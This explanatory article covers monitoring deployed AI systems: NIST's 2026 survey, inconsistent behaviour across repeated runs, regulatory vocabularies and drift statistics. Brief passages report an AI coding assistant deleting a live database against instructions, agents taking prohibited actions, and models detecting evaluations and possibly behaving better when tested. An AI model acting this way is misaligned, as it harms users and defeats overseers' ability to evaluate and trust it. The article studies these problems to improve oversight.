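# Monitoring deployed AI systems: the lack of agreed terms and methods, and the effort to standardise them

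## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves, and what NIST's 2026 survey found

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it once it is in at least partial real use, to find out whether it still does its job and whether it does harm. The measurements range from automatic counts of errors and delays to staff reading a sample of conversations. Companies monitored ordinary software in this way long before modern AI, but monitoring AI systems is a newer practice, and practitioners do not yet share a vocabulary or a set of proven methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the field in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent".

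### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers test AI systems before release, often at length. One weakness of these tests is that the same input does not always produce the same output. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually generates its answers partly by chance, so an assistant that handles a request correctly in testing may get the identical request wrong after release.

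Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the size of this effect in business work such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. They had 18 models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 66.50%, but it completed only 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 fell from 57.37% to 17.60%. If Claude Opus 5 had faced the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 3 in 10,000 tasks all 20 times. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in the remaining tasks, which it completes only sometimes or never.

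Newer models show the same pattern. The best agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) on *CoworkerBench* (2026), a set of everyday office tasks, ran on Astra 6.2. Of the 94 tasks it attempted three times, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. It succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 32 tasks, and on 16 of those a failing attempt did something the task prohibited, which is worse than leaving the work undone.

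An average success rate shows none of this. Suppose two assistants each answer 80% of requests correctly. One always fails on the same fifth of the requests, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any request. The company running the first can send the requests it fails on to staff, but the company running the second can't tell which requests to send. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the average over all tasks is the system's "outcome consistency". A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds at it or always fails, because the measure is meant to assess consistency, not accuracy. The first assistant scores 1.0 and the second 0.36.

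Repeating tests more times before release would expose much of this variation, so variation is only a partial argument for monitoring. Rare failures are harder to catch this way. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand attempts has a 98% chance of not appearing in 20 test runs, but an assistant that holds 10,000 conversations a day will make it about ten times a day.

A second weakness of laboratory tests is that they simplify real conditions. The simulated customers in the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues cooperate and want the same thing throughout the conversation. Real customers change their minds, leave things out and ask about things no tester thought of. Rabanser and colleagues list systems that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses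 advice that was illegal to follow. Rao and colleagues point to an airline that was held legally responsible for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger.

The third weakness is specific to recent AI. Some models can distinguish a test from real use, and might behave better in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

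These scores measure an ability that models show when asked. They do not establish that a model notices tests unprompted, or that it acts differently when it does, and the researchers treat them as an upper limit. The possibility that models do both has nonetheless disrupted actual evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned (inclined to pursue aims its developer did not intend). The model had commented so often on being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

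### From release to the first warning sign

An invented example shows what monitoring adds. An airline wants an assistant to decide refund requests. It buys the underlying model from an AI company, the developer. The airline is the deployer because it offers the assistant to its customers. Before release, the airline tests the assistant on 500 old requests, and 97% of the assistant's decisions match the ones staff made at the time.

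After release, the airline needs a metric, a quantity it can compute every week. It chooses the share of refund decisions that are correct. To establish which are correct, experienced staff take a random sample of 400 conversations each week and decide the cases afresh. Their decisions serve as ground truth, the answers against which the airline scores the assistant. This is slow and expensive, but simpler metrics, such as the share of conversations that end without a complaint, can mislead because a conversation can look the same whether the assistant refunds the right booking or the wrong one. In the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

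Over the first four weeks the assistant decides 95% of the sampled cases correctly. The airline uses this figure as its baseline, the reference for comparing later weeks. It then sets a threshold, the value at which somebody must investigate. Chance alone moves a weekly figure from 400 cases by about one percentage point in either direction. With a threshold of 94%, an assistant that had not changed would set off an alarm about one week in seven, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The airline chooses 92%, which would cause a false alarm only once in several years but would miss small declines.

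The choice of baseline matters as much. If the airline had kept the 97% from its trial as its baseline and allowed the same fall of three points, its threshold would have been 94%, and the false alarms would have begun in the first months, even with the same assistant and the same data. The timing of these choices also matters, because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that it has passed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends, for this or a similar reason, that testers fix the minimum acceptable results before they start the test runs.

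In the ninth week the figure is 91%, or 364 correct decisions out of 400. This is the first warning sign, but it does not show the cause. The airline may have changed its fare rules while the assistant kept applying the old ones, or the developer may have updated the model. A storm may have brought in a kind of claim that was rare before. The staff who supply the ground truth may have started to read the policy more strictly, in which case the assistant has not become worse. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the airline may need the developer's help to find the right one because it cannot inspect the model itself.

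Some months later, an auditor (an outside party that checks a system or organisation against stated criteria) might ask whether the airline investigated every week when the metric fell below the threshold. The auditor can answer this only because the airline wrote down a metric, a baseline and a threshold. If a second airline measures complaints and has no fixed threshold, the auditor can examine each airline but has little basis for comparing them.

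### The NIST survey

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried out the survey, and its report, NIST AI 800-4, appeared in March 2026. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the US administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'" in the post-deployment period, which starts once a system is in "at least partial working operation". Monitoring includes tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition is wide enough to cover both a dashboard that refreshes every second and a one-off field study by a university. The survey covers only measurement of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out broader matters such as economic trends or how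 many people have adopted AI.

The evidence came from workshops and published literature. The team began in April 2025 with 23 papers, from which it drafted a set of monitoring categories. It also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked them to propose categories, suggesting that about six should be enough. Staff revised the result and took it to practitioners in three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives the total as over 250. The difference does not affect the findings.) Participants at the largest workshop devised their own categories before seeing the draft, which reduced the risk of the draft influencing them. By the cut-off in June 2025, the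 collection had grown to 87 papers.

Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, a method called thematic coding, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers agreed. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim.

A study of this kind is good evidence of what practitioners and researchers report as difficult. It cannot establish how common or serious a difficulty is, because the participants were not a random sample of the organisations that run AI systems. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some people in both groups. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up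 a larger share of the literature. These differences reflect what each group discusses and cannot establish which problem does more damage.

The survey's six categories appear below, each with an example from the airline's assistant.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | The weekly share of correct refund decisions |
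| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and outages during a holiday rush |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs | Whether passengers understand why the assistant refused a refund |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Messages written to trick the assistant into granting refunds |
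| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the assistant handles passengers' data as privacy law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Whether wrongful refusals fall mostly on one group of passengers |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. In the example, the wrong refusal is a failure of functionality, but it is also a low-quality output, which belongs under human factors. If consumer law entitled the passenger to the money, it is a compliance matter too. Two airlines could therefore both follow the scheme and count the same error under different categories.

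The difficulties that practitioners raised fall into three types. A gap is an area that has had too little exploration or attention, such as how to establish baselines and thresholds. A barrier is a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring, such as the shortage of good ground truth. An open question is one that nobody has settled, such as who should be responsible for monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that these types also overlap. For example, the report lists the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a barrier, while NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the survey, lists methods for detecting it among the gaps.

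Some gaps and barriers are specific to one category of monitoring. Others apply across all six, and the survey groups these under five headings: trusted methods and tools, visibility and transparency, pace of change, organisational incentives and culture, and resource requirements.

Terminology has no group of its own among the five, which is odd because it is part of the main finding. In the publication's abstract, Rao and colleagues describe practices, methods and terms as "scattered across the field", but the survey supports this far better for methods than for terms. The evidence on methods is ample, with both participants and papers describing a lack of standards and guidelines. The evidence on terminology consists mostly of isolated remarks. For example, one paper states that "AI incident" has no clear definition, and another states that international standards and EU law mean different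 things by "AI system". Showing that terms are scattered too requires comparing their definitions directly.

NIST suggests that the six categories can serve as a common language for the branches of monitoring. They may well help two specialists see that they work on different things, but they do not settle what either specialist means by "drift" or "incident". NIST regards the work as unfinished. A further workshop in May 2026, on how to handle AI incidents, drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the workshop's results in November, lists monitoring and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

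## The different names for monitoring and the duties attached to them

Before modern language models arrived, four professions already had names for watching a product or system in use. Software engineers call it monitoring or observability, US federal security staff call it continuous monitoring, bank supervisors call it ongoing monitoring, and makers of medical devices call it postmarket surveillance. EU lawmakers later adapted the medical term into "post-market monitoring" for AI. The duties attached to these similar names differ in who has to do the watching and what they look for, so a company can fulfil every duty under one name without fulfilling any under another.

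### Where the names come from

In software engineering, monitoring means tracking whether a running service responds, how quickly it responds, and how many requests fail. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software companies were settling on DevOps (development plus operations), which builds such checks into the development process. MLOps followed for machine learning, and firms have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents.

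The term "observability" comes from control theory, where the engineer Rudolf Kalman used it around 1960 for systems whose internal state can be worked out from their outputs. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) define it for software as "the ability to measure and understand a system's behavior during operation", and treat it as what makes monitoring possible. In a system that scores loan applications, for example, an alarm that goes off when refusals double is monitoring, while observability means having kept enough data to find out why.

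Both ideas are harder to apply to machine learning, because a faulty model usually keeps running and gives some wrong answers instead of crashing. Leest and colleagues therefore argue that engineers need to record events outside the software too, such as a sales campaign that changes who applies. They held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. In six of the groups, teams tracked summary figures for the model's predictions, but in only four did they track business outcomes such as conversion rates or prevented losses. Engineers have no agreed rule for choosing between the two. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the lack of accepted standards or guidelines among 19 challenges.

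The term "continuous monitoring" comes from rules for government computers. In 1997 the White House Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to review their security controls, such as access rules and staff screening. A 2002 law required at least one assessment a year. NIST's guidance for agencies, *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), describes a shift away from complete assessments at a single point in time. It defines the newer practice as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk.

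Dempsey and colleagues explain in a footnote that "continuous" and "ongoing" here mean often enough to support those decisions, and that data is always collected at discrete intervals. An agency might check configuration settings very often because they change all the time, but check its rules for screening staff only rarely. A participant at one of NIST's 2025 workshops on AI asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", although NIST had said 14 years earlier that it does not, at least for security.

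NIST's glossary gives *continuous monitoring* more than one meaning. One definition describes it as awareness that supports an organisation's risk decisions, and does not mention security. The entry for the security version, *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, also covers using automated tools to track people suspected of misusing a system, which is a different activity.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, the 2025 policy on how federal agencies use AI, lists "continuous monitoring" among the cybersecurity policies that agencies must bring into line with it, but uses "ongoing monitoring" for the duty to watch the AI itself. This duty applies to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to credit. Agencies must test these systems and have people review them periodically. They must look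 for harm to performance and security, and for changes in the system, its data or its setting. But Rao and colleagues cite the memorandum for its "continuous monitoring" requirements, so a reader who knows the phrase from cybersecurity could easily look for the wrong requirements.

Banks came to monitoring through their use of statistical models. A model that predicts loan defaults from past loans can go wrong even if nobody changes it, because customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It describes ongoing monitoring as an evaluation of "the extent to which a model is performing as expected" despite changes in products, clients, data or markets. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion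 in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may still act against unsafe practices.

The regulators' guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or agents. The regulators explain in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. Other AI models, such as a conventional credit score, remain in scope. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. The objection seems fair as far as terminology is concerned, because the best-established definition of monitoring in finance does not cover the kind of AI that NIST's survey was mainly about.

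The fourth tradition comes from medical devices. A manufacturer tests a device on a limited number of patients and then sells it to many more, so rare faults may appear only after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration defines postmarket surveillance as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection, analysis, and interpretation of data" about a marketed device. Manufacturers must carry out surveillance in this narrow sense only when the agency orders it for a particular device, though separate duties to report harm apply more widely. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers in general to carry out postmarket surveillance.

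The EU's AI Act reuses much of the device regulation's wording. Article 3 of the amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which providers (the Act's word for developers) "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" they supply. The stated purpose is "identifying any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions", a phrase that also ends the device regulation's definition.

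Article 72 requires developers of high-risk AI to carry out the monitoring this definition describes. They must collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks and follow a written plan. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the plan.

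In EU law, national authorities carry out "market surveillance" by checking products on sale. The term is easily confused with "post-market surveillance", which a manufacturer carries out on its own devices.

### Who must watch, and for what

The table compares the definitions. The AI Act has two rows because Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems their own monitoring duty.

| Term | What is watched | Who must watch | How often | What triggers action | Who receives the result |
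|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and observability (engineering) | Service health, data, predictions | Nobody by definition; usually the engineers | The team decides | Alarms that the team sets | The team |
| Continuous monitoring (US federal security) | Security controls, weaknesses and threats | Federal agencies | As often as the risk requires | Risk above the level the agency tolerates | Officials who decide whether the system may keep running |
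| Ongoing monitoring (M-25-21) | Performance, security and harmful effects of high-impact AI | Federal agencies | Periodically, at no fixed interval | Signs of an adverse impact | The agency; OMB may ask how it applies the practice |
| Ongoing monitoring (SR 26-2) | Whether a model performs as expected | Banks, though the guidance is not binding | Depends on the model, its importance and new data | Results outside the bank's own thresholds | The bank |
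| Post-market monitoring (AI Act, Article 72) | Performance of high-risk AI and its compliance with the Act | The developer | Throughout the system's lifetime, at no fixed interval | Any need for corrective or preventive action | The developer; authorities can ask for the plan |
| Monitoring of operation (AI Act, Article 26) | How a high-risk system operates in use | The deployer | No fixed interval; the developer's instructions guide it | Reason to think that the system presents a risk | The developer, and the authorities if there is a risk |
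| Post-market surveillance (EU medical devices) | Safety and performance of a device | The manufacturer | Throughout the device's lifetime, with periodic reports | Any need for corrective or preventive action | The manufacturer, certification bodies and authorities |

None of the texts on AI or bank models sets a monitoring interval. An organisation that promises "continuous" or "ongoing" monitoring has therefore not yet committed to any particular frequency, whether weekly, monthly or yearly.

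The larger difference is in who must do the monitoring. The bank regulators address the organisation that uses a model, while Article 72 binds the organisation that built it. Bank supervisors worry about losses at a particular bank, which depend on how that bank uses its models. Article 72 comes from product regulation, which starts with the manufacturer because the manufacturer can see reports from many customers and can change the design.

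### One credit model under several definitions

A hypothetical case shows how the duties divide. A software company sells a system that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. The system is a conventional statistical model, not a generative one. Ten banks use it, including a large American bank with a subsidiary in Germany.

The AI Act treats the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the company must carry out post-market monitoring once the duty applies. The American bank follows SR 26-2 at home. Its German subsidiary is a deployer under the Act, but Article 26 lets financial institutions fulfil the monitoring obligation by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so the subsidiary presumably still has to suspend the system if it appears to present a risk, and to alert the company and the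 authorities.

Each quarter, the American bank compares the defaults that the system predicted with those that occurred. This fits the Federal Reserve's description of ongoing monitoring, but it does not fulfil the company's duty as developer under Article 72. To use the bank's figures for that purpose, the company must obtain and analyse them. Because the Act refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, the company probably needs a contract that gives it access.

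The company pools results from all ten banks and checks whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. This is post-market monitoring, and it does not replace the bank's own monitoring. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to monitor the models it buys, even when the seller withholds the code and data.

The bank and the company can reach opposite conclusions from accurate data. Suppose ten banks each lend to 10,000 people, and the system predicts 300 defaults at each. Nine banks have 300. The American bank has begun lending to self-employed people and has 500, or 5% against a forecast of 3%, which clearly calls for an investigation. The company sees 3,200 defaults among all 100,000 borrowers, or 3.2% against 3%, a gap it might attribute to the economy.

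Pooling complaints can also reveal a problem that a single bank would miss. Suppose an update makes the system misread joint accounts, and justified complaints at every bank rise from an average of three a year to five. A bank that averages three would get five or more by chance in nearly one year out of five. The company's total would rise from 30 to 50, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 years.

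Other activities at the bank count as monitoring but meet neither definition. Engineers watch response times and missing inputs, which they call monitoring. Security staff test whether outsiders can reach the applicants' data. This resembles what NIST calls continuous monitoring, although NIST wrote its guidance on that for federal agencies. Both groups could find no problems for a year even if the scores became useless in that time.

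Even the quarterly comparison is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Teams in three of the seven sessions held by Leest and colleagues described this kind of problem, in which a system's own interventions hide the outcomes needed to check it. The bank can follow the guidance conscientiously and still not know how many good customers it turns away, and a company that relies on the banks' figures will not know either.

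Small changes to the case would alter which duties apply and who has them. If the company rebuilt the system on a generative model, SR 26-2 would no longer cover it, but the AI Act would, since scoring individuals' credit is high-risk whatever the technology. If the German subsidiary put its own name on the system, it would become the provider under Article 25 of the Act and take over the duty in Article 72. As a financial institution, it could then build that duty into the monitoring it already does under financial law, provided the protection was equivalent.

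### Where monitoring meets evaluation, human oversight and audit

An evaluation assesses a system at a particular time, often before release, while monitoring follows the system in use. The two can use the same methods. A company that reruns its pre-release tests on the live system every month is both evaluating and monitoring it. Official texts differ on which activity includes the other. Rao and colleagues count evaluation as one type of monitoring, while the Federal Reserve treats monitoring as part of validation, its term for evaluating whether a model performs as expected. Validation generally begins before a bank first uses the model.

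Human oversight concerns the power to intervene. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop it. A loan officer who overrides a score they distrust is overseeing one case, while a colleague who counts overrides across the bank each month is monitoring, since a sudden rise might be the first sign of a fault. The Act blurs this distinction because overseers are also expected to "duly monitor" the system's operation and notice anomalies, so developers, deployers and individual overseers all "monitor" under the same law. Article 12, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, separates the developer's post-market monitoring from the deployer's monitoring of operation, and requires high-risk systems to be able to log events relevant to each.

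Practitioners at NIST's workshops asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The bank guidance has a reasonably clear answer. A bank's internal auditors evaluate whether its practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, and they generally don't repeat the work of validating a model. In the example, the risk team discovers that 5% of borrowers defaulted instead of 3%. The auditors check whether the team discovered this in time, told the right people and followed the bank's policy.

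This answer works less well outside banking. Rao and colleagues include compliance among their six categories of monitoring, but many auditors also check systems against laws and standards. Article 72 requires the developer itself to evaluate whether its system continues to comply. Independence does not reliably distinguish monitoring from auditing either. Dempsey and colleagues allow agencies to use security assessments by a system's own operators only if independent assessors have validated them, so federal continuous monitoring already includes something close to an audit.

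How often a system was checked used to be a fair way to tell auditing from monitoring, because auditors came only once. But a workshop participant complained that third-party evaluations are often "one-off events", and participants wanted lasting arrangements for outsiders to evaluate systems continuously. If an outside firm checked the bank's credit scores every day against the requirements of the AI Act, the work could be called either auditing or monitoring.

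## Drift: one word for several kinds of change, and measures that disagree

Organisations that monitor AI systems often look for "drift", a word that can refer to almost any change in a system or its surroundings after release. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges that practitioners face. It is difficult partly because common measures of drift can give opposite results on the same data, and partly because researchers have defined the word in contradictory ways.

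### What can change after release

Let x stand for an input, such as a passenger's refund request, and y for the correct output, such as the decision that the airline's rules require. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. It has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes which requests arrive, while P(y | x) describes which decision is correct for a given request. The four possible explanations for the airline assistant's fall to 91% in its ninth week affect these two terms differently. A storm that brings in an unusual kind of claim changes P(x), which is called data drift. New fare rules give the same request a different correct answer, which changes P(y | x) and is called concept drift. A model update changes only the assistant's answers, so the assistant can get worse without any drift in the data. If the staff who supply the ground truth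 become stricter, P(y | x) seems to change in the airline's records even though the rules are the same.

Performance degradation is a fall in how well the system does its task, whatever the cause. Drift does not always lead to it, and it can occur without drift.

The joint distribution also factors the other way, into P(y) × P(x | y). Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each correct answer, while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. Seasonal flu is a common example. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, as do 20% of other patients. In a month when 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 31% chance of having flu. When 40% of patients have flu, that chance is 73%. Flu still causes the same symptoms, but P(y | x) has changed, and so has P(x), because more patients have fevers. The same event therefore fits the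 descriptions of label shift, concept drift and data drift, unless the definitions of these terms include conditions that exclude it.

### The same words in different papers

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to supply those conditions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). They collected definitions of "covariate shift", a common name for data drift, from seven papers. Some required P(y | x) to stay the same, but under one, covariate shift occurs when P(y | x) changes. Another paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent.

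They proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of the inputs x and the answer y. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone, and concept shift, their name for concept drift, is a change in P(y | x) alone. When the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, they use P(y) and P(x | y) instead, and call a change in P(y) alone "prior probability shift".

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, cited the proposal but defined concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues called dataset shift. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(y | x) "real" concept drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. They also list earlier meanings of "virtual drift", which include both a change that moves the boundary between classes and a change that does not affect the target concept.

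Some later researchers knew of the narrow definitions and chose not to use them. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, describes the scheme of Moreno-Torres and colleagues but adopts the broad meaning of concept drift, partly because a growing number of publications use it. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(x), so that the term still applies when another kind of drift occurs at the same time, and "pure covariate drift" for the narrow sense. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found seven names for a change in P(y | x), including "population drift", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues had recorded as another name for covariate shift.

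In medical AI, Dolin, Li and colleagues returned to the narrow definitions in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). The table compares three of these vocabularies.

| What changes | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Gama and colleagues | Dolin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in P(x, y) | Dataset shift | Concept drift | Data shift |
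| P(x) only | Covariate shift | Virtual drift | Covariate shift |
| P(y \| x) only | Concept shift | Real concept drift | Concept drift |
| P(x) and P(y \| x) | No name of its own | Real and virtual drift together | No name of its own |
| P(y), with P(x \| y) unchanged | Prior probability shift | Drift in prior probabilities; by the formal definition, often real concept drift too | Label shift |

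If a company reports that it found "no concept drift", a reader who uses Gama and colleagues' definition will conclude that neither the inputs nor the correct answers changed, but under Dolin and colleagues' definition the inputs may have changed completely.

The case in which P(x) and P(y | x) both change has no name of its own. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set it aside because they thought it was rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. Bayram and colleagues state that the two changes often happen together in practice. If they are right, the narrow definitions exclude a common situation, such as a storm in the same month as new fare rules.

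Even a precise definition can fail when the inputs are new. If an airline starts selling a new kind of ticket, it has no earlier P(y | x) for requests about those tickets to compare with the current one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept drift is ill-defined in such cases, and proposes a replacement that engineers can estimate from samples.

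### Two ways to measure a change in inputs

The most widely used measure of data drift in banking is the population stability index (PSI). A lender that predicts defaults over 12 months must wait a year to count them. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, banks therefore compare current customers with those in the data used to build the model, which they can do immediately. They sort customers into groups, by income for example. If qᵢ is a group's original share and pᵢ its current share, then

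PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A group adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share has gone up or down, so increases and decreases do not cancel out.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name of the population stability index (PSI) and its usual cut-offs to a text Lewis published in 1994. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not connect these cut-offs to any defined size of change or to sample size. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) observes that people use the cut-offs without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

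The upper cut-off also varies. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets it at 0.2. A hospital that follows the library would therefore treat a PSI of 0.22 as a "significant change", while a bank that follows Lewis would treat it only as a reason to investigate.

A chi-squared test serves a different purpose. It shows whether chance alone could plausibly explain the difference between two samples. For each group in each sample, O is the observed count and E is the count to expect if both samples came from the same population:

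χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With four groups, chance alone produces a result above 7.8 one time in 20. So 7.8 is the critical value at the 5% level, and statisticians conventionally call a higher result significant.

### One insurer, several verdicts

A hypothetical travel insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. At release, cancelled flights, delays, lost luggage and illness each accounted for 25% of claims. The shares are now 35%, 25%, 22% and 18%. The terms of the PSI are 0.034, 0, 0.004 and 0.023. They add up to about 0.06, so the inputs are stable by Lewis's rule.

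If these shares come from 200 claims in each period, the counts were 50 in every group and are now 70, 50, 44 and 36. For cancelled flights, the expected count in each sample is 60, the average of 50 and 70. Doing the same for every group gives a χ² of 6.0, below 7.8, so the insurer cannot rule out chance. If the same shares come from 10,000 claims in each period, the PSI is still 0.06, but χ² is 50 times as large, about 300, and chance is no longer a credible explanation.

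The two measures are closely related, despite their different results. If nothing has changed, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes, approximately follows the chi-squared distribution. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses this relationship to check whether online experiments assign users at random. With four groups, the relationship implies that a PSI cut-off of 0.1 matches the 5% test only when each sample has about 156 members. The cut-off misses changes that the test would detect in larger samples, and raises more false alarms than the test in smaller ones.

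The result at 200 claims also depends on how the insurer treats its original shares. Potgieter and colleagues treat them as fixed and known, so only the new sample is subject to chance. On that assumption, χ² is 12.6 and the change is significant.

Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure, which divides the change in each group's share by a standard deviation and averages the results. This measure does not depend on sample size. They recommend treating a value above 0.1 as practically significant, and the insurer's value is 0.12.

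| Measure | Result for the insurer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PSI with Lewis's cut-offs | 0.06 | Stable |
| Chi-squared, two samples of 200 | 6.0 | Not significant |
| Chi-squared, 200 new claims against fixed shares | 12.6 | Significant |
| Chi-squared, two samples of 10,000 | About 300 | Significant |
| Effect size of du Pisanie and colleagues | 0.12 | Practically significant |

The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of measure. If the insurer combined cancelled flights and illness into "trips that did not take place", and the other two types into "problems during a trip", the shares would move only from 50/50 to 53/47 and the PSI would fall to 0.004. Empty groups cause a worse problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the PSI becomes infinite if a group disappears, but Potgieter and colleagues write the formula so that it leaves out any group with no current members.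 If illness claims stopped and the other three types each rose to a third of the total, the formula used by Potgieter and colleagues would give 0.07. The insurer would record this as stable, even though a type that usually made up a quarter of its claims had disappeared.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25. With ten groups and samples of 50, it did so about 24% of the time even when the population had not changed. With samples of 500 and a true PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 only about 0.03% of the time. They regard both results as failures. The false alarms clearly are, but the low rate in larger samples is easier to defend because, under Lewis's rule, a change of 0.1 warrants investigating the model, not rebuilding it.

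Significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, although few banks would consider the change important. Both groups of researchers therefore discuss methods in which the user first decides how much change is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category. Potgieter and colleagues then test whether the change exceeds that limit. This seems the most sensible approach, but choosing the limit is a business decision, and two companies may choose different limits.

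### Why a change in inputs says little about performance

None of the measures so far compares the system's decisions with the correct ones. Suppose the insurer's system correctly decides 95% of claims about cancelled flights, 90% of those about delays, 90% of those about luggage and 85% of those about illness. Overall accuracy is the average of these figures, weighted by each group's share of claims. It is 90.0% with the original shares and about 90.9% with the new ones. The change in inputs has slightly improved accuracy, because the claims that the system handles best have become more common.

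Now suppose that the shares stay at 25% each but accuracy on illness claims falls to 45%, perhaps because the policy now covers conditions it used to exclude. The PSI and χ² are both 0, so a company that monitored only its inputs would detect no change. Overall accuracy is 80%, but the system decides most illness claims wrongly.

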